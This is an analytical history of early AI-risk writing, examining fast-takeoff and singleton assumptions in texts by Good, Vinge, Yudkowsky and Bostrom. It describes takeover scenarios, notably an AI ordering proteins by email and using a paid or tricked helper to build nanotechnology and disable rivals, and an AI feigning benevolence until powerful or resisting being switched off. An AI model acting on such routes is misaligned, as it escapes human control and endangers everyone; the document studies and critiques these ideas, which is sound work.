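# Singleton and fast-takeoff assumptions in the founding texts of AI risk

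## The authors, their institutions and the basic ideas

Between 2000 and 2014, two small organisations made the first detailed case that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. They were the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. In the best-known version, an AI system begins to improve itself, quickly pulls far ahead of everyone else, and then shapes the future according to whatever goals it has.

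That story depends heavily on two assumptions. One is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days rather than decades. The other is a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top. Critics, some of them colleagues of the authors, disputed both early on. People still argue over how much of the danger remains if AI improves gradually, if many systems share the lead, or if the winning AI does exactly what its owners tell it to.

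### The two institutes

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, wrote much of its early theory. The institute ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012. It shifted from outreach to mathematical research in 2013, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

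The institute changed its name that year because it had agreed to avoid confusion with Singularity University, a separate organization that had bought the Summit. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) added that researchers had warned it against any name that sounded narrow or partisan.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 with an initial term of three years. According to Sandberg (2024), in the insider's history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute at first focused more on the ethics of human enhancement than on AI, and had three salaried researchers besides the director. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. FHI later grew to about 40 people. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising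 from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The two groups belonged to the same circle. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. FHI also helped start the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006. The blog carried both the theory and the writing of Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate who was the leading early critic of fast takeoff and the most persistent. The forum LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, which later became Hanson's personal blog.

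The main founding texts, in order of date:

- 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, on designing a self-improving AI that stays benevolent.
- 2002: Bostrom, *Existential Risks*, a survey of ways humanity could come to grief, AI among them.
- 2003: Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- 2005: Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a write-up of remarks he had first published in 2002.
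- 2008: Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a volume that Bostrom co-edited.
- 2010: Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute's short overview of its position.
- 2012: Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will*, on the goals an advanced AI might have.
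- 2013: Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on the returns to investing in better minds.
- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

These texts build on an older idea, which the British statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good reproduces the core passage). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

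Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but not how quickly. Suppose the first such machine needs twelve months to design its successor, and each generation brings an equal gain. If each generation works twice as fast as the one before, the design times are 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and every generation arrives within 24 months. If each successor is instead so much harder to design that the time doubles, the fifth arrives after 31 years. Both outcomes are consistent with Good's loop. Yudkowsky and colleagues likewise wrote that better AI speeds up AI research, while diminishing returns slow it down as researchers use up the easy improvements. They expected the first effect to be stronger, but they also called the rate hard to estimate.

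Good was hopeful in 1965. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. He wrote that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make," provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." By 1970 he was more worried about control. In a passage quoted by Luke Muehlhauser (2012), writing as lukeprog in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good warned that switching off the power might fail, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He thought people would have to watch its motivation, as they do with politicians.

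Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, also found an early forecast of a singleton. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would soon dominate the others, so every nation would have to hand control to a machine or submit to a nation that had. Eventually one supreme authority would rule the whole Earth. In Cade's argument, rivalry between states leads to this outcome even if the machines improve slowly.

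Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the most influential statement of the idea before the two institutes existed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. He saw four possible routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

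Vinge added a claim about speed to Good's argument. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. He thought that minds able to run such trials much faster still would open a similar gap, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after they arrived. He admitted that he had only analogies to go on. He also thought hardware design might grow too complex to automate, in which case hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and superhuman intelligence would never emerge.

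The Singularity Institute and Bostrom made the idea of a single winner central. The institute argued that the first mind past a certain threshold decides the outcome. Neither Good nor Vinge had argued that one machine must defeat all the others. Good wrote of the *first* ultraintelligent machine but gave it no rivals, and two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence run through networks or ordinary users.

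### AI research before deep learning

When the institutes began, AI meant programs that did one thing well. Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, could only play chess. Some researchers had started to use the term "artificial general intelligence" for AI that could do many kinds of task. Few people outside this circle expected it soon. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not think AI was moving fast, and that FHI was unusual in taking the radical possibilities seriously.

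The Singularity Institute expected a new idea to supply the missing piece. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and reported that most of the field also saw software as the bottleneck. This matters a good deal for the speed of takeoff. If chips keep getting cheaper for decades before somebody writes the right program, there will be plenty of hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. A sudden leap by a small team would then seem plausible, but much less so if every gain requires a bigger and more expensive computer than the last.

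The same expectation shaped the institute's plans for safety. Its aim was "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable while it improves itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues used the chess computer Deep Blue to explain the approach. Nobody could prove from its code that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. They hoped one might likewise guarantee what an AI is trying to do without predicting what it will achieve. That hope fits a program whose programmers write its goal in readable code. Today's systems are built with deep learning, in which training adjusts a vast set of numbers inside a neural network, and no line of code specifies the resulting goal.

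Another school based its forecasts on hardware. Vinge did so, as did Bostrom in a 1997 paper, which estimated that computers would become powerful enough for human-level AI between 2004 and 2024. Even the 2010 overview listed enormous datasets and hardware for "computation-hungry algorithms" among the advantages that earlier researchers had lacked. In 2012 a neural network running on graphics chips won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field adopted the approach. According to Sandberg, the advances of that decade surprised even insiders. Nearly all the founding texts predate those advances, and *Superintelligence* came out only two years after the contest.

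### Six terms

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6*, part of a 2014 reading group on his book, lists his three classes as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). Later writers have often used "slow" for smooth progress, even when it is quick. The LessWrong essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes this usage and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

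Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It is somewhat like a block of flats under one management, which may be an elected committee or a single landlord. The tenants live as they please, but only the management decides about the locks and the rent. Unlike a landlord, who is subject to the courts, a singleton has no authority above it. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine.

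A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A Monopoly player who owns nearly the whole board has something like it, since she can bankrupt the others but may choose not to. Real cases are harder to judge. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader suggested that the United States had such a lead in 1945, when it alone held atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from the German invasion, which cost it far more than the bombing of a few cities would have.

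Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. For example, a tutoring app whose training rewards good ratings from pupils may learn to praise wrong answers. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for cases where the AI in some sense knows that it is acting against the developer's intent. The paper calls it a mistake if an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

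In misuse, by contrast, the AI does as its user asks, and the user wants to do harm. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write letters in the style of a bank is misusing it. FHI looked at malicious use in an influential 2018 report, but Sandberg writes that the institute's main focus was risk from AI systems "with no human maliciousness".

Shah and colleagues define misuse as something a user does against the developer's wishes, which leaves out cases where the threat is the developer or a government that controls it. Those cases fall under power concentration, in which a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why AI might make this easier. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5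 million. Leaders have to keep the support of the people whose work they depend on, but they could ignore those people if machines did all the work.

### Four claims that often travel together

The familiar story of AI catastrophe combines four claims: AI progress will jump, the takeoff will be short, one system will end up ahead of the others, and that system will have the wrong goals. People tend to accept or reject these claims together, but each can be true while the next is false.

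A jump in capability can happen without a short takeoff. For example, a laboratory might find a missing algorithm one afternoon that takes its program from useless to the level of a competent engineer. If every further gain then needed new chip factories, which take years to build, superintelligence might arrive forty years later. Shah and colleagues plan for the opposite possibility, a short takeoff without a jump. They assume that capabilities will not leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they assume no limit on how fast progress could be in calendar time, because automated research could accelerate itself. An ability that doubled every month for two years would grow nearly seventeen-million-fold without a jump.

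A short takeoff need not produce a single winner. Suppose five companies use similar chips and methods, and the slowest is three weeks behind the fastest. If the takeoff lasts a year (moderate on Bostrom's scale, though very short historically), all five go through it at nearly the same time. If it lasts two days, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts, unless the key method leaks within hours. The length of a takeoff is therefore little help in predicting whether one company will win unless we also know how far apart the competitors are and how easily they can copy each other.

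Finally, the winner may have exactly the goals its makers intended. One country's AI could outclass all the others and faithfully carry out the orders of the head of government. This AI would be aligned, but whether the outcome was tolerable would depend on who gave the orders. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) treat misalignment and misuse as severe dangers that are in tension with each other. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques that do not are possible in principle. Misalignment can also occur without a winner, since a thousand companies could each run a slightly misaligned system without any of them being powerful enough to rule.

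## The Singularity Institute's case that the first AI decides the outcome

### A race against nanotechnology

The Singularity Institute began with a plan to quickly build the decisive AI itself. Yudkowsky (2000) described it in *The Plan to Singularity* in January of that year, before the Institute existed. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next improvement, until it surpassed people. His target was 2010, though he thought 2005 would be better.

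Those dates were a deadline rather than a forecast, and the deadline came from molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build machines atom by atom, including machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky estimated that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer, in 2040. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone. He argued that nanoweapons lack the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons that make nuclear war unlikely. In a 1999 mailing-list message, he had put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30%.

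He thought money and programmers could plausibly bring AI forward by ten years, but that nobody could bring uploading forward by thirty. He concluded that AI had to come first, and wrote that humanity was in no position to be picky about what kind of superintelligence it got.

In this story, the danger was that people would use nanotechnology as a weapon, and AI was the remedy. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky treated the "deliberate misuse" of nanotechnology as a virtual certainty. Yudkowsky later disowned his writing from before 2003. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's main complaint about the early plans was that they ignored how hard and how important it is to give an AI the right goals.

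The plan of January 2000 proposed an open-source effort modeled on Linux, because Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. An industry would grow around the effort, selling AI as a tool for writing and debugging software. He put the starting cost at about $100,000. After the Institute opened in July, he added a note that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private research team do the job with fewer resources. The Institute's best guess, published on its website that autumn, was that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding.

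Neither the war nor the AI came by its predicted date. Garfinkel counts both predictions as clear misses, though he also says he picked his examples to show Yudkowsky's record at its weakest. The missed dates don't refute the claim about what happens once the first AI exists, but the dates and the claim both rest on the premise that a few people with the right ideas could write a general mind on an ordinary budget. The evidence so far is against that premise, since the companies with the strongest systems today spend billions of dollars on computing power.

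### Designing for the worst case

Within eighteen months Yudkowsky's requirements had become much stricter. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) required an AI to be Friendly from the point where it can make plans in the real world, however intelligent it became after that. He thought AIs might improve enormously past the human level, and very quickly by human standards, so a design that worked only up to that level was no use to him.

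He asked designers to be conservative in the way an engineer is. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume that few drivers will use it, whereas the engineer should assume that heavy lorries will fill it from end to end. For AI, this meant that designers should assume nobody can restrain the system by force, and that a safeguard must not depend on the system being ignorant, deceived or only moderately clever. An AI that behaves well only because it believes its owners can switch it off does not meet this standard, because a cleverer version may work out that they cannot.

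That leaves the AI's own motives. Yudkowsky wanted the same system to act well whether it controlled a city's traffic lights or served as the "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. He also wanted it to do the right thing even when its programmers had defined the right thing wrongly. He expected little help from governments. In his policy chapter, he marks regulation and relinquishment (agreeing not to build AI) as harmful, and selective support for particular projects as helpful. In the 2000 plan, he had been ready to move the open-source work to Australia, or if necessary China, to escape inconvenient laws.

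Designing for the worst case is a sound rule for engineers. If a bridge is built to hold a full load of lorries and they never come, the builders have wasted some steel. But a design assumption is not a prediction, and nobody plans a city's transport on the basis that lorries will fill every bridge. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote only that very fast AI improvement was possible, but by 2008 he was predicting it.

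### A chain reaction of improvements

The fullest early statement of the Institute's view is the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Its argument for a fast takeoff starts with a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, each of which may split another atom. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The number of neutrons shrinks toward zero if *k* is below 1 and grows until something stops it if *k* is above 1.

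Enrico Fermi's team built the first working reactor in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite bricks. On 2 December they pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. After each pull the neutron level rose and then flattened. After the last pull it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. The level doubled fourteen times, a roughly 16,000-fold increase, with *k* at only 1.0006.

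Yudkowsky drew two lessons for AI. The first was that a system's behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in what people put in, since the physicists had added their bricks steadily. The second was that nobody could have predicted the speed of the reaction from the speed of physics research. AI research might likewise move slowly for decades and then produce a system that improves in days.

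For an AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Suppose a program starts with 100 improvements to its own code. If *k* is 0.9, they lead to 90 more, then 81, and the process stops after about 1,000 in total. If *k* is 1.1, they lead to 110, then 121, and the fiftieth round after the start adds more than 11,000. A researcher watching only the first two or three rounds would see little difference between the two cases.

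The argument's weak point is that nothing keeps *k* constant. An AI will probably make the easy improvements first, so *k* may start at 1.1 and fall below 1 a few rounds later. Fermi could predict the layer at which his reactor would start because he understood uranium, but nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence in 2008. Yudkowsky later warned that he did not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy. The reactor example makes a sudden takeoff conceivable, but showing that one is likely requires other evidence.

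### From intelligence to physical power

The chapter's argument also depends on the AI being able to act on the physical world, and Yudkowsky offered one example of how it could. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, designs some useful ones, and orders them by email from commercial laboratories. Someone it has paid or tricked mixes the proteins when they arrive. They form crude molecular machines, which build better machines, until the AI has full nanotechnology. He guessed that this might take about a week, much of it spent waiting for deliveries. In that week, a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do about 19,000 years' worth of human thinking.

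He used the term "rapid infrastructure" for the AI's eventual means of changing the physical world on a large scale and at its own speed. Once it had this, the AI would not need armies, blackmail or economic pressure. The plan of 2000 had aimed to develop AI before nanotechnology, but here nanotechnology was a tool the AI would use.

Yudkowsky stressed that the story was only something he had thought of himself. A chain of five or six steps is improbable if every step has to work, but he answered that the AI would not depend on any single chain. He compared it to a hacker who combines several minor weaknesses to take over a computer and looks for another way in when one is closed.

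That is a fair reply to an objection about proteins alone, but a weaker one to the worry that every route includes slow steps. Cells take time to grow, parcels take days to arrive, and designs for new machines usually fail a few times before they work. The scenario assumes that enough thought can replace most of this trial and error. A partial test came in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction and no molecular nanotechnology followed. But AlphaFold is a specialised tool with no plans of its own, so it gives some evidence of what structure prediction achieves by itself and very little of what a superintelligence could do with it.

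### The first mover and the choice of strategy

Yudkowsky called it a "first-mover effect" when the future depends mainly on the first mind to cross some key threshold of intelligence. This requires that the first AI be able to wipe out humanity if it is hostile or indifferent, and to protect humanity from every later AI if it is Friendly.

His examples show that the lead does not have to be long. In one, an AI starts improving itself and reaches superintelligence within weeks, while its rivals are too few and too far behind to interfere. In another, two AIs are almost level. One solves protein folding three days before the other and gets nanotechnology six hours before it, which is enough time to disable its rival. In a third, the first AI to spread through the internet keeps the others out, then slows competing projects by economic or covert means. The second example is the most interesting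 for the dispute over singletons because it implies that many competing AIs would not prevent a singleton if a six-hour lead is enough.

He also pointed to humans and chimpanzees as a precedent. The two species are close evolutionary relatives, but humans ended up with all the technology because they developed it slightly earlier.

The chapter then sorts plans for reducing the risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one well-funded and talented group to succeed at one task. A majoritarian strategy needs most people in some large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to go along. A unanimous strategy fails if even one group refuses. Which of them can work depends on what AIs are able to do:

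| Can one hostile AI cause a global catastrophe? | What can protect humanity? | Strategy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not if most AIs are Friendly | A majority of Friendly AIs | Majoritarian |
| Not if one Friendly AI exists | That AI together with human institutions | Local, and fairly easy |
| Yes, if it is the first past the threshold | A Friendly AI that gets there first | Local, and extremely hard |
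| Yes, at any time | Nothing | Unanimous, so hopeless |

Yudkowsky compared the hopeless case to dealing cards from a pack in which the ace of clubs means extinction. If the dealer never stops, that card will turn up. He expected the local case, which he thought extremely hard but at least possible for a small group. A team would have to make the first AI Friendly at the first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He reckoned that raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

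He considered leaving the problem to smarter humans, but doubted they would come in time. He thought upgrading an uploaded brain would take more computing power, and probably better brain science, than writing an AI from scratch, just as enlarging a living bird to the size of a jumbo jet would be harder than building the jet. He still wanted Friendly AI to arrive before nanotechnology, though his reasons had changed since 2000. He now argued that a Friendly AI would help people cope with nanotechnology, and that if nanotechnology came first, its tiny, enormously powerful computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly.

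The damage a lone defector can do depends partly on the defences it meets, and people choose those. This makes it hard to accept Yudkowsky's claim, in this part of the chapter, that humans have no more say in whether a lone defector can cause a global catastrophe than in the speed of light. Laboratories could, for example, refuse to make proteins for customers they have not checked, which would close the route he described. He would presumably reply that a superintelligence would find another route, and that may be right. But whether it could depends on how far ahead the AI is, and so on how fast it grew and what everybody else had built by then.

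Yudkowsky relaxed the claim about speed in December of the same year, during a long argument with Robin Hanson on their shared blog. In a post called *What I Think, If Not Why* he wrote that the takeoff did not have to last a week, and that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". He also described what he expected by default. Researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, its values drift as it does so, and they freeze for good once it becomes clever enough to protect them. (The Friendly alternative was to take its values from what humanity would want on reflection, an idea he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition.)

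Hanson answered in the comments that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. A one-week takeoff doesn't need secrecy, because the world has no time to react. So the slower the takeoff, the more a single winner depends on rivals and governments failing to notice, catch up or act.

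### Planning for the sudden case

The chapter's most influential argument is about how to plan without knowing how fast AI will grow. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, calling them "the dominant probability", but admitted that he could not calculate this from any confirmed theory. He therefore wanted a plan that would do no harm if he was wrong.

He argued that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If people prepare for slow growth, expecting to learn from early accidents and pass laws as they go, and growth turns out to be sudden, they will have no chance to learn from the first accident. If they instead work out how to make the very first AI Friendly and growth turns out to be slow, they will already have a good design and can switch to persuading everyone else to use it. He again used the example of a bridge. A car can safely cross a bridge built for lorries,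 but a lorry may bring down a bridge built for cars. He concluded that preparing for sudden growth should leave people better off in either case.

The argument is strongest when the extra preparation takes little time or effort. A laboratory choosing how securely to test a new model should allow for the model being much more capable than expected, because excessive precautions would only lose it some time. The argument is weaker when preparing for one case uses up resources needed for the other.

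For example, suppose that work on the sudden case would cut the risk of disaster from 90% to 80% if growth is sudden, and from 40% to 35% if it is gradual. Suppose also that spending the same money on laws, inspectors and international agreements would cut the risk from 40% to 20% if growth is gradual, but would achieve nothing if it is sudden. Work on the sudden case is then the better use of the money only if the chance of sudden growth is above 60%. Yudkowsky would have said that it was. But the argument was supposed to tell people what to do without a reliable forecast, and in this example the right choice depends on the forecast.

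A group that waits to see whether AI will jump in intelligence before switching to a majoritarian strategy may also use up the time that strategy needs. Yudkowsky wrote in the same chapter that a majoritarian strategy is workable only for people who have decades to spend on it, since they must build a movement from nothing and then defeat its opponents.

Some of the Institute's technical work also does not carry over to deep learning. The Institute wanted a guarantee, built into the AI's code, that the AI's goals would survive a billion rounds of self-modification, but a deep learning system has no written goal to which such a guarantee could apply. Other parts of the work have aged better. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, and this warning applies to trained systems as much as to hand-written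 ones.

The most serious objection concerns the institutions the plan encouraged. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay published on LessWrong in late 2025, argues that the plan was a bad one even given what people knew at the time. It says a small team could never be sure it had found every hidden flaw in its design, so it would either never switch the AI on, which made the plan pointless, or do so recklessly. Success would also have given a few people world-altering power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. The essay adds that the plan predictably drew others into the race and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention or money. Its example is DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg first encountered the idea of general AI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, and which approached the investor Peter Thiel through an introduction from Yudkowsky.

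Several readers defended the Institute. One pointed out that trying to build an AI and telling the world about AI are separate decisions, and that giving talks and making introductions are part of the second. He doubted that DeepMind's founders were racing the Institute, since they followed a very different technical path and probably expected the Institute to fail. He also argued that someone would eventually build superintelligence, and that a large international project would face most of the same problems. Another reader, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, remembered their aims as doing technical research, building a public field and improving decision-makers' judgement.

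The distinction between building and telling weakens the claim that the plan itself started the race, but it does less to weaken the complaint about calls for a pause. Anyone who believes that a small team must win has a reason to see a treaty as a distraction. That attitude does harm mainly if AI grows slowly, because a treaty would then have had years to work. The comparison with the bridge therefore supports designing with wide safety margins, but it is a poor guide to how a movement should divide its people and political effort.

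### A more cautious summary in 2010

Two years later, the Institute condensed its position into a short paper with milder wording. In a section headed "An Intelligence Explosion May Be Sudden", Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the first AI able to do research as well as a human *might* reach superintelligence rapidly. They gave no figure in days or weeks, but considered growth too fast if it outran the ability of researchers and policy-makers to develop adequate safety measures. By that standard, a five-year takeoff could be too fast if those measures took ten years to develop.

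They supported the guess by suggesting that because humans are the first species able to build a technological civilisation, we may well be the dumbest that could. We started building cities as soon as we were barely clever enough, not after evolution had refined our intelligence to some natural limit, so much greater intelligence could be possible.

The claim about the first AI also became weaker. The paper compares humans to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but mattered because it came first. Human intelligence may likewise shape civilisations far beyond Earth, and the first self-improving AIs, in the plural, may have a similarly large impact for similar reasons. This comparison does not require a singleton, because a molecule can influence everything that follows without defeating any rivals.

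The Institute's list of useful work had also grown. Friendly AI was still its main approach, partly because AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. But the list included better forecasting, better institutions and international cooperation to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. These are mostly majoritarian measures that would be useful if AI grew slowly, so the Institute was, on paper at least, no longer planning only for sudden growth.

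### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The question left over from 2008 was whether *k* for an AI would be above or below 1. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put this question in a form that researchers could study. He called the key quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI invests thought in improving itself, for example by finding a better algorithm or a way to get more or faster computers. It can then think more or better, and it invests the additional thought in further improvement. The returns are how much each round yields compared with the one before.

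He described three possibilities. In the "fizzle", each further gain in ability requires exponentially more effort, so *w* units of work yield only log(*w*). An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908 units, using natural logarithms. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and after that the figure barely changes. In this world people could build an artificial genius, but a million such geniuses would achieve little more than one, and life would go on much as before.

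In the "combustion" scenario, AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Each AI contributes a small share of total progress, and growth speeds up smoothly as AIs become cheaper and take over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. He noted that such a future would hardly be calm, since Hanson had predicted that the economy would eventually double in a month to a year.

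Yudkowsky himself expected the "explosion", and he explained it with a detail of Fermi's reactor. About 0.6% of the neutrons in a reactor come out late, and Fermi's reaction needed them to sustain itself. The immediate neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946, which was too low to keep the reaction going. If they alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. For an AI, a new chip factory is like a late neutron because it helps but takes years to build. Rewriting its own software and renting or stealing other people's computers take almost no time. If these quick improvements are enough to keep the process going, the AI does not have to wait for the slow ones.

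The process is also harder to control in an AI than in a uranium reactor, which does nothing to push out an absorbing rod once a physicist inserts it. An AI with a goal has a reason to look for ways around whatever is slowing it down.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns are high comes from human evolution. If intelligence worked as in the fizzle, each step up should have taken far longer than the last. *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like hominid, came roughly two million years before *Homo erectus*, which came somewhat less than two million years before us. Had the second step been ten times as hard, it would have taken twenty million years. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

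Brain size suggests something similar. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but humans have achieved far more than that ratio would predict. In his debate with Hanson, as Garfinkel reports, Yudkowsky attributed the gap to a small improvement in the brain's architecture, and added that chimpanzees do not outperform humans in any branch of science. Humans have since developed everything from farming to computers with brains they could not enlarge, speed up or rewire. An AI could make all three changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

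The evidence counts against a strict fizzle, at least up to the human level. It is less helpful beyond that, because years are a crude measure of selection pressure, and what evolved easily may be hard to engineer, or the reverse. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, which Yudkowsky discussed, because only a species that evolved intelligence can wonder how difficult it was to evolve.

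AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a more specific objection, that it is far from clear early humans were a great leap beyond other hominids in what evolution selected for, which was short-term physical and social success. They look extraordinary because we judge them by science and technology, which evolution was not selecting for. AI companies do try to produce those abilities and have every reason to do so from the start, so they would probably build systems somewhat worse than humans at human work before building better ones, and people would see the gap closing.

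Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky argued in the debate with far more confidence than his evidence supported. In the more modest 2013 paper, Yudkowsky presented the subject as an open problem and asked each side to write down its assumed curve of returns so that others could check it against history. His conclusion about the danger has not softened, judging by the title of the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI announced in 2025.

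Even if returns were shown to be high, that would not settle who wins. Yudkowsky allowed that the thing improving itself might be one AI or "a global population of AIs", and a whole economy of AIs could go through an intelligence explosion together. For one AI to win, its improvements must also stay exclusive to it for long enough, rather than leaking to competitors, being sold to them or being discovered by them independently at about the same time.

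## Bostrom's case, from the singleton paper to Superintelligence

### A neutral idea

Bostrom approached the idea of a single winner through politics rather than programming. In his 2005 paper on the singleton, he asked what the world would gain or lose if one agency made the final decisions, and treated AI as only one of several ways such an agency might arise.

Bostrom defined a singleton broadly enough that it needs no president or capital city. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as one. A moral code might also count if its followers favoured each other and could detect cheats, since everyone else would then benefit from adopting it. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules so quietly that people hardly noticed it. But a world government would not be a singleton if there were independent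 space colonies within reach of Earth.

Singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Bostrom's examples were arms races, a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources, and evolutionary competition that ends in a world nobody would have chosen. He added a state or small group that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else. That lead might create a singleton, but he thought a singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

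He also saw the danger of letting everything depend on a singleton. When one state ruins its economy, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours show that there is a better way. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because it has no neighbours. It might also last forever if surveillance and mind control let it stop every challenge from within.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The trend is weaker than it sounds, since the United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. More importantly, the prediction has no date and could come true through treaties over several centuries, without any takeoff.

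### A first superintelligence without rivals

Bostrom described a much faster route in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), published between his first remarks on singletons and the full write-up. The paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Bostrom thought the step from the computers of the day to human-level AI looked much harder than the step from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take "a matter of days rather than years".

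He added that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival. It could bring about almost any outcome and stop anyone who tried to interfere, and the weapons it developed could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Bostrom did not use the word "singleton" in this paper, but such a machine would fit his definition.

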